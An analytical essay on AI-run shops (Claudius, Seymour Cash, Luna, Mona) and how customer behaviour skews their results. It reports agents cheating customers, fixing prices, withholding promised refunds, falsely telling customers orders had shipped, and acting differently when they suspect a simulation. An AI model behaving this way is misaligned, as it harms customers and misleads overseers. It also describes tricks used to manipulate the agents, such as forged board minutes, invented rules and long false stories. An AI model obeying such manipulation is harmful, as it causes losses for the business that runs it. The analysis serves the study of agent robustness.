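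## When did employees help the shopkeeper instead?

The employees who tricked and teased the shopkeeping agents also gave them business advice, warned them about the law and reported thefts. The organisers at Andon Labs and Anthropic also stepped in when a deal or a prank had gone too far. This help made the agents look better at running a shop than they were.

### Advice on running the shop

During the first phase at Anthropic, an employee suggested that Claudius rely on pre-orders for specialised items. Until then it had only responded to requests for what to stock, which risked leaving it with goods that nobody bought. Claudius took up the idea and announced a service called "Custom Concierge" in its Slack channel.

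This was sound advice, although a pre-order priced below cost still loses money. Anthropic didn't say how long the service ran, but the idea lasted in some form, since payment links in the second phase let Claudius collect money before ordering.

Anthropic listed the Custom Concierge among the things Claudius did well, as an example of adapting to its users. Claudius deserves some credit for acting on a good idea, but a customer suggested it. If customers had offered no business advice, Claudius would have had fewer successes of this kind.

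One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, even though they would pay more without it. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering codes again within days.

Claudius may have resumed the discounts because it forgot its new policy. Anthropic said that memory was a substantial problem in the first phase. Sycophancy is another possible explanation. Claudius may have both granted the discounts and agreed to end them because the person in the chat wanted it to. The correction would then last only until somebody asked for the opposite. Better notes would fix the forgetting but might do little about the sycophancy.

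Some advice didn't get even that far, such as the warning about the Coke Zero, which Claudius ignored.

### Warnings from colleagues

Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to go ahead with the engineer's onion contract when a colleague told them it would break the Onion Futures Act. Seymour then promised to stick to legal bulk buying. Anthropic reported no further onion contracts, so the correction probably lasted, but it only had to prevent one unusual kind of deal.

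Claudius's offer of an illegal wage began with an employee's attempt to help. A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way to find out who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become, in effect, its security officer.

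Another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire people and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, adding that the job "would need CEO approval anyway". That approval would have been a weak safeguard, because Seymour, the CEO, had seen nothing wrong with the onion contract.

The colleague's warning stopped a bad response to the thefts, but Anthropic didn't say whether Claudius ever found a good one. It also didn't date the two incidents. If the onion contract came first, Claudius proposed an illegal wage even after Seymour had promised to keep to legal business.

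Both warnings came from a third person who was not part of the deal and had presumably read about it on Slack. At most online shops, a customer's chat with the shop is private, so no bystander can step in. If the engineer had arranged the onion contract in a private chat, nobody else would have seen it and objected. But staff also used the open channel to learn which tricks produced coupons.

At another company, the agent that ran the $1 Happy Hour was about to fill orders it could not afford when someone questioned the promotion. In its alert to Andon Labs, the agent said that "Craig", whom it called a trusted adviser, had warned it about the shop's finances. Andon Labs didn't say who Craig was, but he was probably a customer, since agents in the network sometimes gave customers grand titles.

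After Craig's warning, the agent asked Andon Labs only whether to revise "some pending Happy Hour orders", and how to balance its relationships with customers against the shop's survival. It eventually cancelled the orders, but Andon Labs didn't publish its reply to the agent, which may have influenced the agent as much as Craig's warning did. Andon Labs also didn't say whether the agent tried a similar promotion later.

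Andon Labs found that its own employees or well-meaning customers could provide "an effective counterweight" to the steady flow of exploitative requests by reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible. Andon Labs didn't report how often people gave these reminders or how long the effect lasted, though the return of the discount codes suggests that it could wear off within days.

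The agents also got an automatic message each day asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. Andon Labs used it to monitor what the agents were trying to do, but it should have worked as a reminder too. A person who questions a particular deal while it is still open may be harder to ignore than a general daily message.

### Help from the organisers

Claudius's original instructions said that it could ask Andon Labs questions for free. In its second report, Anthropic thanked two people for keeping the shelves stocked in their own offices and two more for sales advice, but didn't say whether the shop paid for any of this. Anthropic also wrote that its three agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both for physical work such as deliveries and for getting out of trouble with customers.

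The organisers' approval of purchases did the most to prevent large losses. It stopped the $5 MacBooks, and a similar review of emails stopped the request to MIT for algorithms. But the reviewers let many poor decisions through. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each when it had only around $1,600. After an error message, it bought three and had about $100 left. Backlund said they would block a purchase such as a ten-inch titanium cube for $6,000. The shops' accounts therefore leave out the most extreme bad purchases.

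Andon Labs also handled refunds by hand. Once, when customers were asking for their money and the staff didn't respond for a while, a chief executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 treated the delay as a catastrophe. After half an hour it was writing about an "apocalypse" in capital letters, and it created many notes and tasks that Andon Labs described as practically meaningless. The agent needed the staff's help partly because it couldn't pay refunds itself.

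Claudius did not correct its own mistake after the rigged election either. People had to undo the result. Anthropic reported that the overseers removed the human chief executive, but Petersson recalled that the executive resigned.

The organisers may also have changed some of what customers read. In August 2025, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had begun experimenting with a second, more trusted model that edited an agent's replies before anyone saw them. The second model also blocked some replies so that Andon Labs could see how the agent would react. Petersson didn't say which machines were involved, but these safety experiments could have kept some of the agents' mistakes from customers.

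In 2026, Andon Labs was still giving reminders to an agent on a newer model. The agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that is open to the public. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Customers could not have given this reminder because they had no reason to know about the policy.

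### What would other customers do?

Customers don't have to be hostile to be less helpful than Anthropic's staff. Many would just have no interest in whether the project succeeded.

For example, Backlund said that the agents would tell customers an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. According to Andon Labs, an agent that gave out false information usually apologised and corrected itself when someone pointed out the error. Staff could easily point out errors on Slack, and they might find the agent's excuse entertaining. Other customers might ask about a late order once, then demand a refund and shop elsewhere, and the agent might never learn why.

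Ordinary customers sometimes correct wrong answers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who tried to buy an Olipop soda at Andon Market. Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The reporter explained what an Olipop was and got the drink.

That mistake kept the customer from making a purchase, so the customer had a reason to correct it. A price that is too low benefits the customer, and few shoppers would argue against their own discount as the Anthropic employee did. Customers would then report the errors that annoyed them, but many of the errors that cost the shop money would go unreported.

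Some wrong answers hurt both the shop and its customers. For a time in the first phase, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. An employee who noticed could report the problem and pay later, while a stranger might give up on the purchase or take the snack without paying.

Unhappy strangers may also warn other people instead of telling the agent. In spring 2026, Andon Market had a 2.6-star rating, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM*. This is weak evidence of bad service, because some reviews may have come from people who dislike the idea of an AI-run shop.

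The unlocked fridge at Anthropic relied even more on goodwill. One of the interviewers at Latent Space recalled that it got a camera to check that people paid. If the report of thefts was true, some people stole even in an office where they could run into the shop's organisers. A later machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had no locks or sensors, "just the honor system" and a makeshift camera, according to the newspaper's article, which To Vima republished.

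Theft would probably be worse if the customers were strangers. When Andon Labs opened a public shop, it gave theft prevention as one reason for hiring people, Blooloop reported.

Theft can wipe out a snack shop's profit. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. If customers take three and pay for two, the shop receives 2 × $3 = $6 for goods that cost it 3 × $2 = $6. An agent could therefore make no profit even if it chose its stock well and set sensible prices.

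### Two biases in opposite directions

Exploitation made the agents' results worse than they would have been with ordinary customers, while correction and patience made them better. A simple formula shows why the final profit can't separate the two:

Observed profit = profit with ordinary customers − losses from tricks + gains from extra help

The first shop at Anthropic lost about $200. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published how much tricks cost the shop or how much help saved it, so nobody can say which effect was larger. Two invented examples fit the published loss. If tricks had cost $300 and help had saved $50, the shop would have made a $50 profit with ordinary customers. If tricks had cost $50 and help had saved $300, it would have lost $450. This calculation ignores that ordinary customers would also have bought different things.

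Some of the help only repaired damage that other employees had caused. Without staff pranks, nobody would have needed to block the $5 MacBooks or remove a human chief executive. This kind of help reduces the losses from tricks, but it doesn't make the agent look better than it would have with ordinary customers.

The advice about pre-orders and discounts, the minimum-wage warning, and the manual refunds are different, because the agents could have needed that help with any customers. The Happy Hour falls in between. Employees made it much more expensive, but the agent had launched the promotion itself, and ordinary bargain hunters would also have ordered a lot at $1 an item.

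Andon Labs could have estimated the value of the help, since its staff read almost every customer conversation. Each time someone stepped in, the staff would have had to record what the agent was about to do and roughly what it would have cost. Patience would be harder to measure, because a customer who quietly waits for a late order leaves no record in the chat.

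## How does knowing about the experiment change the customers?

Both the employees who tricked Claudius and those who helped it knew that the shop was an experiment. Psychologists have studied for decades how such knowledge changes behaviour, mainly under the names "demand characteristics" and "the Hawthorne effect". Both ideas explain part of what happened in the office shops, but neither was developed to describe customers who treat the experiment as a game.

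### Demand characteristics

Demand characteristics are cues that reveal a study's purpose to its participants and so change how they behave. The psychiatrist Martin Orne set out the idea in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. In one attempt, he gave participants about 2,000 sheets of numbers, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had instructions on a card to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They kept going for hours, and many later said they had thought it was a test of endurance.

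Orne concluded that people want to be good subjects, which includes helping to confirm what they believe is the study's hypothesis. In an AI company's office, a good subject might well try to make the AI shopkeeper fail. Petersson told Latent Space that one early selling point of the machines was that they gave the labs' researchers a reason to chat with their own model and see how it handled unfamiliar situations. An employee who haggled over a tungsten cube was therefore doing roughly what the organisers hoped for. If Orne is right, these shops should see more attempts at trickery than ordinary ones, particularly the kinds that would interest a safety researcher.

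Other employees could reasonably have guessed a different purpose. Anthropic described Project Vend as a "free-form experiment" on how well AI could handle complex real-world tasks. Orne expected that when a study's purpose is unclear, participants would form different theories about it and respond to its cues in different ways. An employee might copy a Slack profile if they thought the aim was to find weaknesses, or suggest pre-orders if they thought it was to build a working business. This would explain why the same workforce both exploited and helped the agent. It also makes the explanation hard to test, since almost anything a customer did could count as cooperation with the experiment.

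The comparison with Orne's experiments is weak in other ways. His participants worked alone at a tedious task because a person in charge told them to. Nobody ordered Anthropic's staff to trick Claudius, and they were free to ignore it. They enjoyed testing it in front of colleagues, and many would probably have tried the same tricks even if they had thought the results were useless. Orne also believed that people who see too plainly what an experimenter wants may try especially hard to behave naturally. The staff knew that Claudius was a test, but there is little sign that they held back.

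Orne recommended asking people what they think a study is for. Anthropic could have asked some of its customers this and compared their answers with their chats, to see whether the people who expected a safety test were the ones attacking the agent. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reported doing so.

### The Hawthorne effect

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know somebody is studying them. It is named after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting and other working conditions in the 1920s and early 1930s. In the popular version, output rose whenever the researchers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers liked the attention.

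The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and found no such dramatic pattern (*Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, 2011). The original researchers had changed the lights on Sundays, so the first results came on Mondays, when output went up anyway. Levitt and List did find subtler hints of an effect, such as output responding more to changes in artificial light than to changes in daylight.

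In *Systematic Review of the Hawthorne Effect* (2014), Jim McCambridge, John Witton and Diana Elbourne examined 19 studies, nearly all from health research, and concluded that taking part in research can change people's behaviour. But the studies varied so much that the reviewers could say little about when this happens, why, or by how much. They argued that researchers need more specific concepts than a single Hawthorne effect.

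According to the popular version of the Hawthorne effect, staff in the office shop would have behaved better because people were watching, then gone back to normal once they got used to it. This may be true of paying for snacks, since a camera pointed at the fridge. It doesn't fit the chats well, because the attention seems to have encouraged staff to make the agent fail. The review gives no typical effect size that could correct the shop's results. Levitt and List's Monday problem is more useful here, because several things also changed at once during the second phase of Project Vend.

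### Copying in a shared channel

Unlike Orne's participants, who worked alone, Anthropic's staff could watch colleagues deal with Claudius on Slack and copy whatever worked, as they did with the influencer trick.

In the $1 Happy Hour, one customer built on another's deal. The agent offered "Mark" $50 of credit for $1, and "Ben", who had evidently read the offer, asked for 1,000 "of those credits". Mark may only have wanted to pay ahead for something he liked, but Ben saw that the same offer could be worth much more. If the chats had been private, Ben might never have heard of it.

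The agent's messages also included its scores for each customer. In the excerpts from Andon Labs, Mark got 9 out of 10 for both trust and business, and Ben got 10 for both. "Adam", who asked for a Cybertruck, got 8 for trust and 6 for business. Anyone reading the messages could see that a more outrageous offer might earn a better score, which must have made the shop feel even more like a game.

Copying makes it harder to learn from the number of successful tricks. Suppose employees made 200 attempts in 10 groups of 20, with everybody in a group using the same trick. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are with a correlation between 0 and 1. If it were 0.5, the number of independent attempts would be roughly:

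200 ÷ (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 19

A success rate based on these 200 attempts would be about as uncertain as one based on 19 unrelated attempts. The numbers are invented, but anyone who publishes a success rate for a shop with an open channel would need to make a similar correction and record who had seen which trick before trying it.

### A mascot by design

Andon Labs itself encouraged some of the playfulness. Petersson told Latent Space that the company picks its projects partly by asking what would be fun, and that a real vending machine sounded both fun and scientifically useful. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the founders wanted a kind of mascot with a human or pet name. They named it Claudius Sonnet, after the model it ran on.

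Andon Labs later gave the agent a memory of individual customers, which probably improved customer service but also changed the experiment. A customer could now return to a joke days later. The memory might also have helped customers continue a long false story, the method that Backlund said worked best. Neither founder reported whether tricks became more common or more successful after the upgrade.

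Joking could also prolong a failure that the agent had started on its own. Backlund recalled that Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. Employees said this was very cool and asked whether the friend could speak at the office. Claudius replied that they had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. It had invented the friend unprompted, but it made up the excuse only because employees played along. A shopper in a hurry would probably have ignored the remark, and the record would then contain only the first invention.

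### Did customers adapt to the model?

Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that customers might also be adjusting to the model, the reverse of how dogs are said to take on their owners' personalities. This was his explanation for why people treated Claudius like a pet and made more sophisticated attacks on Grok, which he found harder to jailbreak.

This is an unmeasured impression, which Petersson hedged with "I think" and "maybe". Backlund said they couldn't say much about the differences between the two sites. The xAI machine had been running for only a few weeks, while Anthropic's staff had known Claudius for months, so the two groups may have been at different stages of getting used to their shops.

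The name could also explain part of the difference. Andon Labs had designed Claudius as a mascot, while the machine at xAI was known as the Grokbox, which sounds more like an appliance. To separate the effects of model, name and staff, Andon Labs would have had to run Claude at xAI and Grok at Anthropic, preferably under one name and without telling customers which model they were using, though AI researchers might still have guessed the model from its style.

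If Petersson is right, success rates from different offices can't be compared directly, because a tougher model would face tougher attacks. Here is an invented example in which model A resists both kinds of attack better than model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks that work | 5% | 20% |
| Sophisticated attacks that work | 40% | 60% |
| Share of attacks that are sophisticated | 90% | 10% |
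| All attacks that work | 36.5% | 24% |

Model A looks weaker overall because its customers no longer try simple attacks. An evaluator who wanted to rank the models would have to test both with the same attacks.

### When the novelty wore off

Customers also changed over time. Anthropic's staff tired of pressing Claudius for deals and moved on to other tricks. Anthropic later noticed that red teaming had slowed overall. Its staff had tested Claudius for many months, and an AI-run shop in the office had started to feel normal. Anthropic suggested that the novelty "may have been wearing off" and brought in a newsroom to continue the attacks.

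Fewer attempts to fool the agent would make the shop's results look better even if the agent hadn't improved. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs the shop $10. If staff make 100 attempts a month, the shop loses $100. If they get bored and make only 20, it loses $20.

The agent's improvement could also have caused some of the boredom. A shopkeeper that checks its prices gives people less to laugh about, so they try fewer tricks and the accounts improve further. Petersson's remark that the shop had become a bit boring after six months fits this explanation, but the employees may also just have grown tired of the joke.

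Anthropic had a good opportunity to separate the effect of novelty wearing off from that of improvements to the agent, because it opened the New York and London shops later than the one in San Francisco. Staff in the later shops were presumably newer to Claudius, while the agent had the same general improvements everywhere. The improvements would be the likelier cause if tricks had declined in all three cities at once, and novelty wearing off would be likelier if they had declined the same number of months after each opening. The test would be imperfect, because London employees could have read about the San Francisco shop on Slack for months. In any case, Anthropic published its profits for all the locations combined.

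Novelty causes similar trouble in businesses open to the public. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) described a Stockholm café where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over and did somewhat better. He warned that the two models were hard to compare because Gemini ran the café while newspaper coverage of the opening was bringing in unusual demand and attention. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, wrote in a blog post 13 days into the job, *On Running a Real Business*, that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality has to bring them back.

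### The chief executive's record

The same problem affects the best-known numbers from phase two: the 80% fall in discounts under Seymour Cash, alongside half as many giveaways, three times the refunds and twice the store credits. Since Seymour approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it denied, its approval rate was:

8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

The 89% figure covers only requests that Claudius passed on to Seymour. Claudius may have refused others itself, so customers didn't necessarily get their way 89% of the time.

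The fall in discounts is harder to interpret, because the number of discounts depends on how often staff ask and how often the agent agrees. If staff had asked 80% less often, discounts would have fallen by 80% with no change in the agent's behaviour. They would also have fallen by about 80% if staff had asked 55% less often and the agent had become 55% less likely to agree, since 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20. Anthropic didn't publish the number of requests, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

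Phase two's newer models, better prompts and cost records could also have made the agents less likely to agree. Anthropic gave no dates for the periods it compared, so it's unclear which of these changes fell between them. As with the lights at Hawthorne, it's easy to credit the most visible change because of its timing. Anthropic could have tested Seymour's effect by suspending it in randomly chosen weeks and keeping everything else the same, though staff would probably have noticed and rushed to ask for discounts.

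Some of the missing discounts may also have turned into refunds and credits. The table below applies Anthropic's percentages to invented starting numbers, with every item costing $10, each discount worth $2.50, and each giveaway, refund or credit worth $10.

| | Before Seymour | After Seymour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 × $2.50 = $250 | 20 × $2.50 = $50 |
| Giveaways | 10 × $10 = $100 | 5 × $10 = $50 |
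| Refunds | 10 × $10 = $100 | 30 × $10 = $300 |
| Store credits | 10 × $10 = $100 | 20 × $10 = $200 |
| Total | $550 | $600 |

In this example, the shop gives away more money under Seymour despite the 80% fall in discounts. If it had started with only two refunds and two credits, the total given away would fall from $390 to $200. Anthropic didn't publish the starting numbers, but it doubted that Seymour had helped much and wrote that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

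### Does the agent know about the experiment?

The agent may also notice that its situation is unusual. In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that it might move its machines to places where people attacked them less if models improved and noticed how unusual their situation was. That October, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when someone was evaluating it. The same model ran Anthropic's shop later in phase two, but Anthropic's report on that phase doesn't mention Claudius suspecting a test.

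The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from simulated shops. Claude Opus 4.6, competing against other AI models in Vending-Bench, organised a price-fixing cartel and raised the price of its Kit Kats by 75% when a competitor ran short. According to a Sky News story that Radio Royal republished, Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. The website Claude World noted that the model had written about "in-game time" in its plans. Petersson said in his talk that a later model, Claude Fable 5, considered not paying a customer's refund because the customer was "part of the simulation anyway".

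Andon Labs also tested whether this belief changes a model's conduct. Backlund told Latent Space that a model behaved even worse when Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. This is better evidence than the model's remarks, because Andon Labs changed the instructions and watched what happened. But Backlund gave no numbers, and a model could take such instructions as permission to misbehave.

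Models also misbehaved for ordinary business reasons. When Opus 4.6 was considering whether to send a simulated customer a $3.50 refund it had promised, it wrote about the money, the time more emails would take and the chance that she would give up. The excerpt Petersson showed contains nothing about a simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, quotes Fable 5 calling a plan "technically collusion, which is risky" but potentially very profitable. In the five competitive runs covered there, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

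A model may have noticed that it is being tested even if it doesn't say so. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside its scenario. It warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

Noticing a test could also improve a model's behaviour. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may see no harm in cheating them, but one that thinks somebody is judging its ethics may be unusually careful. In an AI company's office, the customers are real people, but many of their requests are tests. A newer model might recognise this and become suspicious of every customer who claims hardship, which would make it look harder to fool than it would be in an ordinary shop. It might also treat the shop as a game. The published accounts of the office shops don't show either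 happening.

Asking an agent is unlikely to settle whether its shop is real or simulated. In her blog post, Luna correctly contrasted her "real lease, real employees, real consequences" with a simulation. During his talk, Petersson put the question to a copy of the same shop's agents that was running in a simulation, and it wrongly answered that it was running a real store on Union Street.

Petersson's team made the copy to get around this problem. They keep an agent's real history up to a chosen moment, clone its environment, and simulate everything that happens afterwards. Petersson reported that agents then show much less awareness of the simulation, especially in the first few turns. The team can also replay one event many times with different models. After a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi marching song that a listener had requested, they replayed the request 25 times for each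 of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. A model that refused all 25 times could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

Andon Labs could do the same with its office shops, by copying an agent just before an employee tried a trick and sending the employee's message to several models. Each model would then face the same attack, and no customer could get bored or adapt to the model. The method would work best for tricks that take one or two messages. In a longer exchange, a simulated employee would have to take over and might be much less inventive than the real one.

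## What happened when the customers were not lab employees?

In late 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal shopped from Claudius and within days had talked it into giving its stock away. In 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to the general public. Nobody has reported a member of the public tricking the agent at either business out of anything valuable, but both businesses spent far more money than the machine in the Journal's newsroom.

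### Three weeks in a newsroom

Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted the trial from mid-November, described it in the article that To Vima republished. Anthropic had invited the Journal to be the first outsider to try a newer version of Claudius, but the trial began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from Anthropic's own first phase. The machine was a cabinet with a touchscreen and a fridge bolted to its side. Stern loaded the goods and logged them by hand. Customers talked to Claudius on Slack, as Anthropic's staff did.

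At first, only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius stuck to its rules. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and Claudius became easier to persuade the more they negotiated.

The larger crowd could explain much of this even if Claudius was no weaker than before, because one persuasive customer is enough to cut prices for everybody. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working and each person tries twice. The chance of at least one success would be:

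5 people: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

70 people: 1 − 0.98^140 ≈ 94%

The 2% figure is made up, and the calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be in a shared channel. But a shop that looks safe with five customers can be almost certain to fail with 70.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius then declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Backlund had said that Claudius always gave in to a story built up over ten or more messages, so either Long met more resistance than usual or she was attempting something much more far-fetched than getting a discount.

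Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, kept the giveaway going. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Barry had made up the rule, and even a real rule about identities would have had no bearing on prices.

Around the same time, Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5 after customers told it the console would be good for marketing. It also approved a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz wine. All of these arrived, and Claudius gave them away. If Andon Labs was reviewing the newsroom's purchases as it did Anthropic's, the reviewer let these through, as reviewers had let through other poor purchases.

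Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes for the journalists, though Stern doesn't mention any of these items arriving. At Anthropic it had refused requests for methamphetamine and even medieval weapons. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers to users. The items offered to the journalists are all milder than methamphetamine, but the offers still make the refusals at Anthropic look less dependable.

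### The forged board papers

After about a week, the newsroom got the second version of Claudius. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came with Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive. Seymour stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests.

Long then came back with a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also forged board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

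Claudius passed this on to Seymour. The two agents talked it over, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything was free again.

Stern thought the papers were obviously AI-generated. Neither agent seems to have checked with Andon Labs, which ran the business and would have known whether it had a board. Claudius had made a similar mistake in the rigged election at Anthropic, where it accepted a claim about who was in charge because someone had written it down. The chief executive could overrule Claudius, but this gave little protection once the customers invoked a board that outranked them both.

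Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. That is plausible for a conversation of 140 messages. A full context window may also have helped Barry, if Long's lengthy story was still in it when he made his demand. It explains less about the forged papers, because Claudius had recently gone back to enforcing its rules and Seymour was a separate agent.

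### Did it lose hundreds of dollars or more than $1,000?

The Journal's headline put the loss at "hundreds" of dollars, but Stern wrote in the article that Claudius was at one point "more than $1,000 in the red". Both can be right, because the Journal returned the PlayStation, which cost roughly $500 at the time. A full refund would have cut a $1,100 deficit, for example, to $600.

This is only the most likely explanation, since Stern gave no final balance. She gave the figure of more than $1,000 before describing the second version, so that figure also excludes whatever the business gave away after the board coup.

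Even the higher figure is only about $14 for each of the 70 journalists, but the total is around five times what the shop at Anthropic lost in its first month.

### Were the journalists ordinary customers?

The journalists didn't work for an AI lab, and their best tricks required no knowledge of how language models work. Long used a Soviet joke and some familiarity with boardroom fights, and Barry invented an office rule. The newsroom trial is good evidence that customers don't need technical skill or a connection to the model's maker to exploit an agent like this one.

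In other ways, these customers were much like Anthropic's staff. They knew that an AI was running the machine as an experiment. They could watch one another on Slack, and they teased Claudius and worked together to outsmart it. Unlike lab employees, they also had a reason to want Claudius to fail, because one of them was writing an article and a failure would make a better story than a success.

Anthropic turned to the newsroom after its own staff began to lose interest in attacking the shop, so it wasn't looking for typical shoppers. Graham later praised the journalists as the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen".

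In the same weeks, Claudius was also running on Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own offices and, by The Decoder's reading, making a steady profit from employees who had grown used to it. The newsroom's agents had the same newer model and a chief executive, but they gave goods away to people who had just met them. This suggests that the profit at Anthropic depended partly on how hard customers tried to get goods for free. Other differences may also have mattered, since the Anthropic shops sold popular branded goods and Anthropic had had more time to fix their tools.

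### Andon Market

The AI agent Luna opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026, with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

Customers pick up a corded phone and tell Luna what they are buying; they can't haggle with it over Slack. Luna then creates the transaction on an iPad with a card reader, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Human clerks greet people and stock the shelves. Fortune (2026) reported that they are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so their wages don't depend on the shop's sales.

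The New York Times visited the shop in its first weeks, and The Star reprinted the report as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The front windows were empty and there was no sign outside. The items inside included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles, all without price tags. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a blog post about another early visit, describes few customers and two employees with apparently nothing to do. Sherwood News found that the shop also stocked tungsten cubes, which were an office joke at Anthropic.

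By September, little had improved. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, walked in on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Screens in the shop showed that the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. An IEEE Spectrum reporter talked to a clerk who was about an hour into his shift. Two people had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

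It isn't clear what the $40,000 went on. The rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of it would come to:

5 × $7,500 = $37,500

That would account for nearly the whole fall. But Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's human staff, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years. If Luna's account did pay the rent, only $2,500 would be left to cover stock, wages and tokens beyond what sales brought in. That seems too little, because revenue was far below the token bill alone, so somebody else was probably paying at least one of the large costs. The balance on the screen is a rough sign that the shop was losing money, but not of how much.

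A newer figure is even harder to interpret. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the shop's iPad displaying "$26,247.21" with no explanation. If that was the remaining balance, it had fallen by almost $34,000 since September, much faster than before. If it was total sales since April, the shop had averaged about $110 a day. The screen also listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, whereas in August the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

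### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. It is managed by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, while human baristas make the coffee. Customers can order from the baristas or talk to Mona by phone, so many of them never need to deal with the AI. A large screen shows the café's revenue and balance and describes the experiment, according to an AFP report in Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* When Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) came out in June, the customers' phone wasn't working, which would have made it even harder to trick the agent.

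The Associated Press reported the first figures in May. The café had taken in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, though PBS, which carried the report, noted that much of the money had gone on one-time costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, calculated that Mona had spent over $16,000 and described the café as on its way out of business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* gave a far more positive account of much the same weeks.

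Neither headline is very reliable, because the $16,000 is simply the fall in the balance. If the takings went into the same account, Mona had actually paid out more:

$21,000 + $5,700 − $5,000 = $21,700

On the other hand, PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among the first items on Mona's list of tasks. If Mona paid it from the budget, most of the missing money might eventually be returned, and the loss would be nearer $3,000. Petersson's figure of about $6,000 for the whole time Gemini ran the café suggests that he also left out some of the set-up costs.

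Mona wasted money on stock. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. It sometimes ordered too much bread. On other days it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quoted Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs arriving at the café, which had no stove. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

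These orders probably weren't the main expense. At ten cents each, the gloves would have cost $300. Missing bread may have done more harm, because a café can't sell sandwiches without it.

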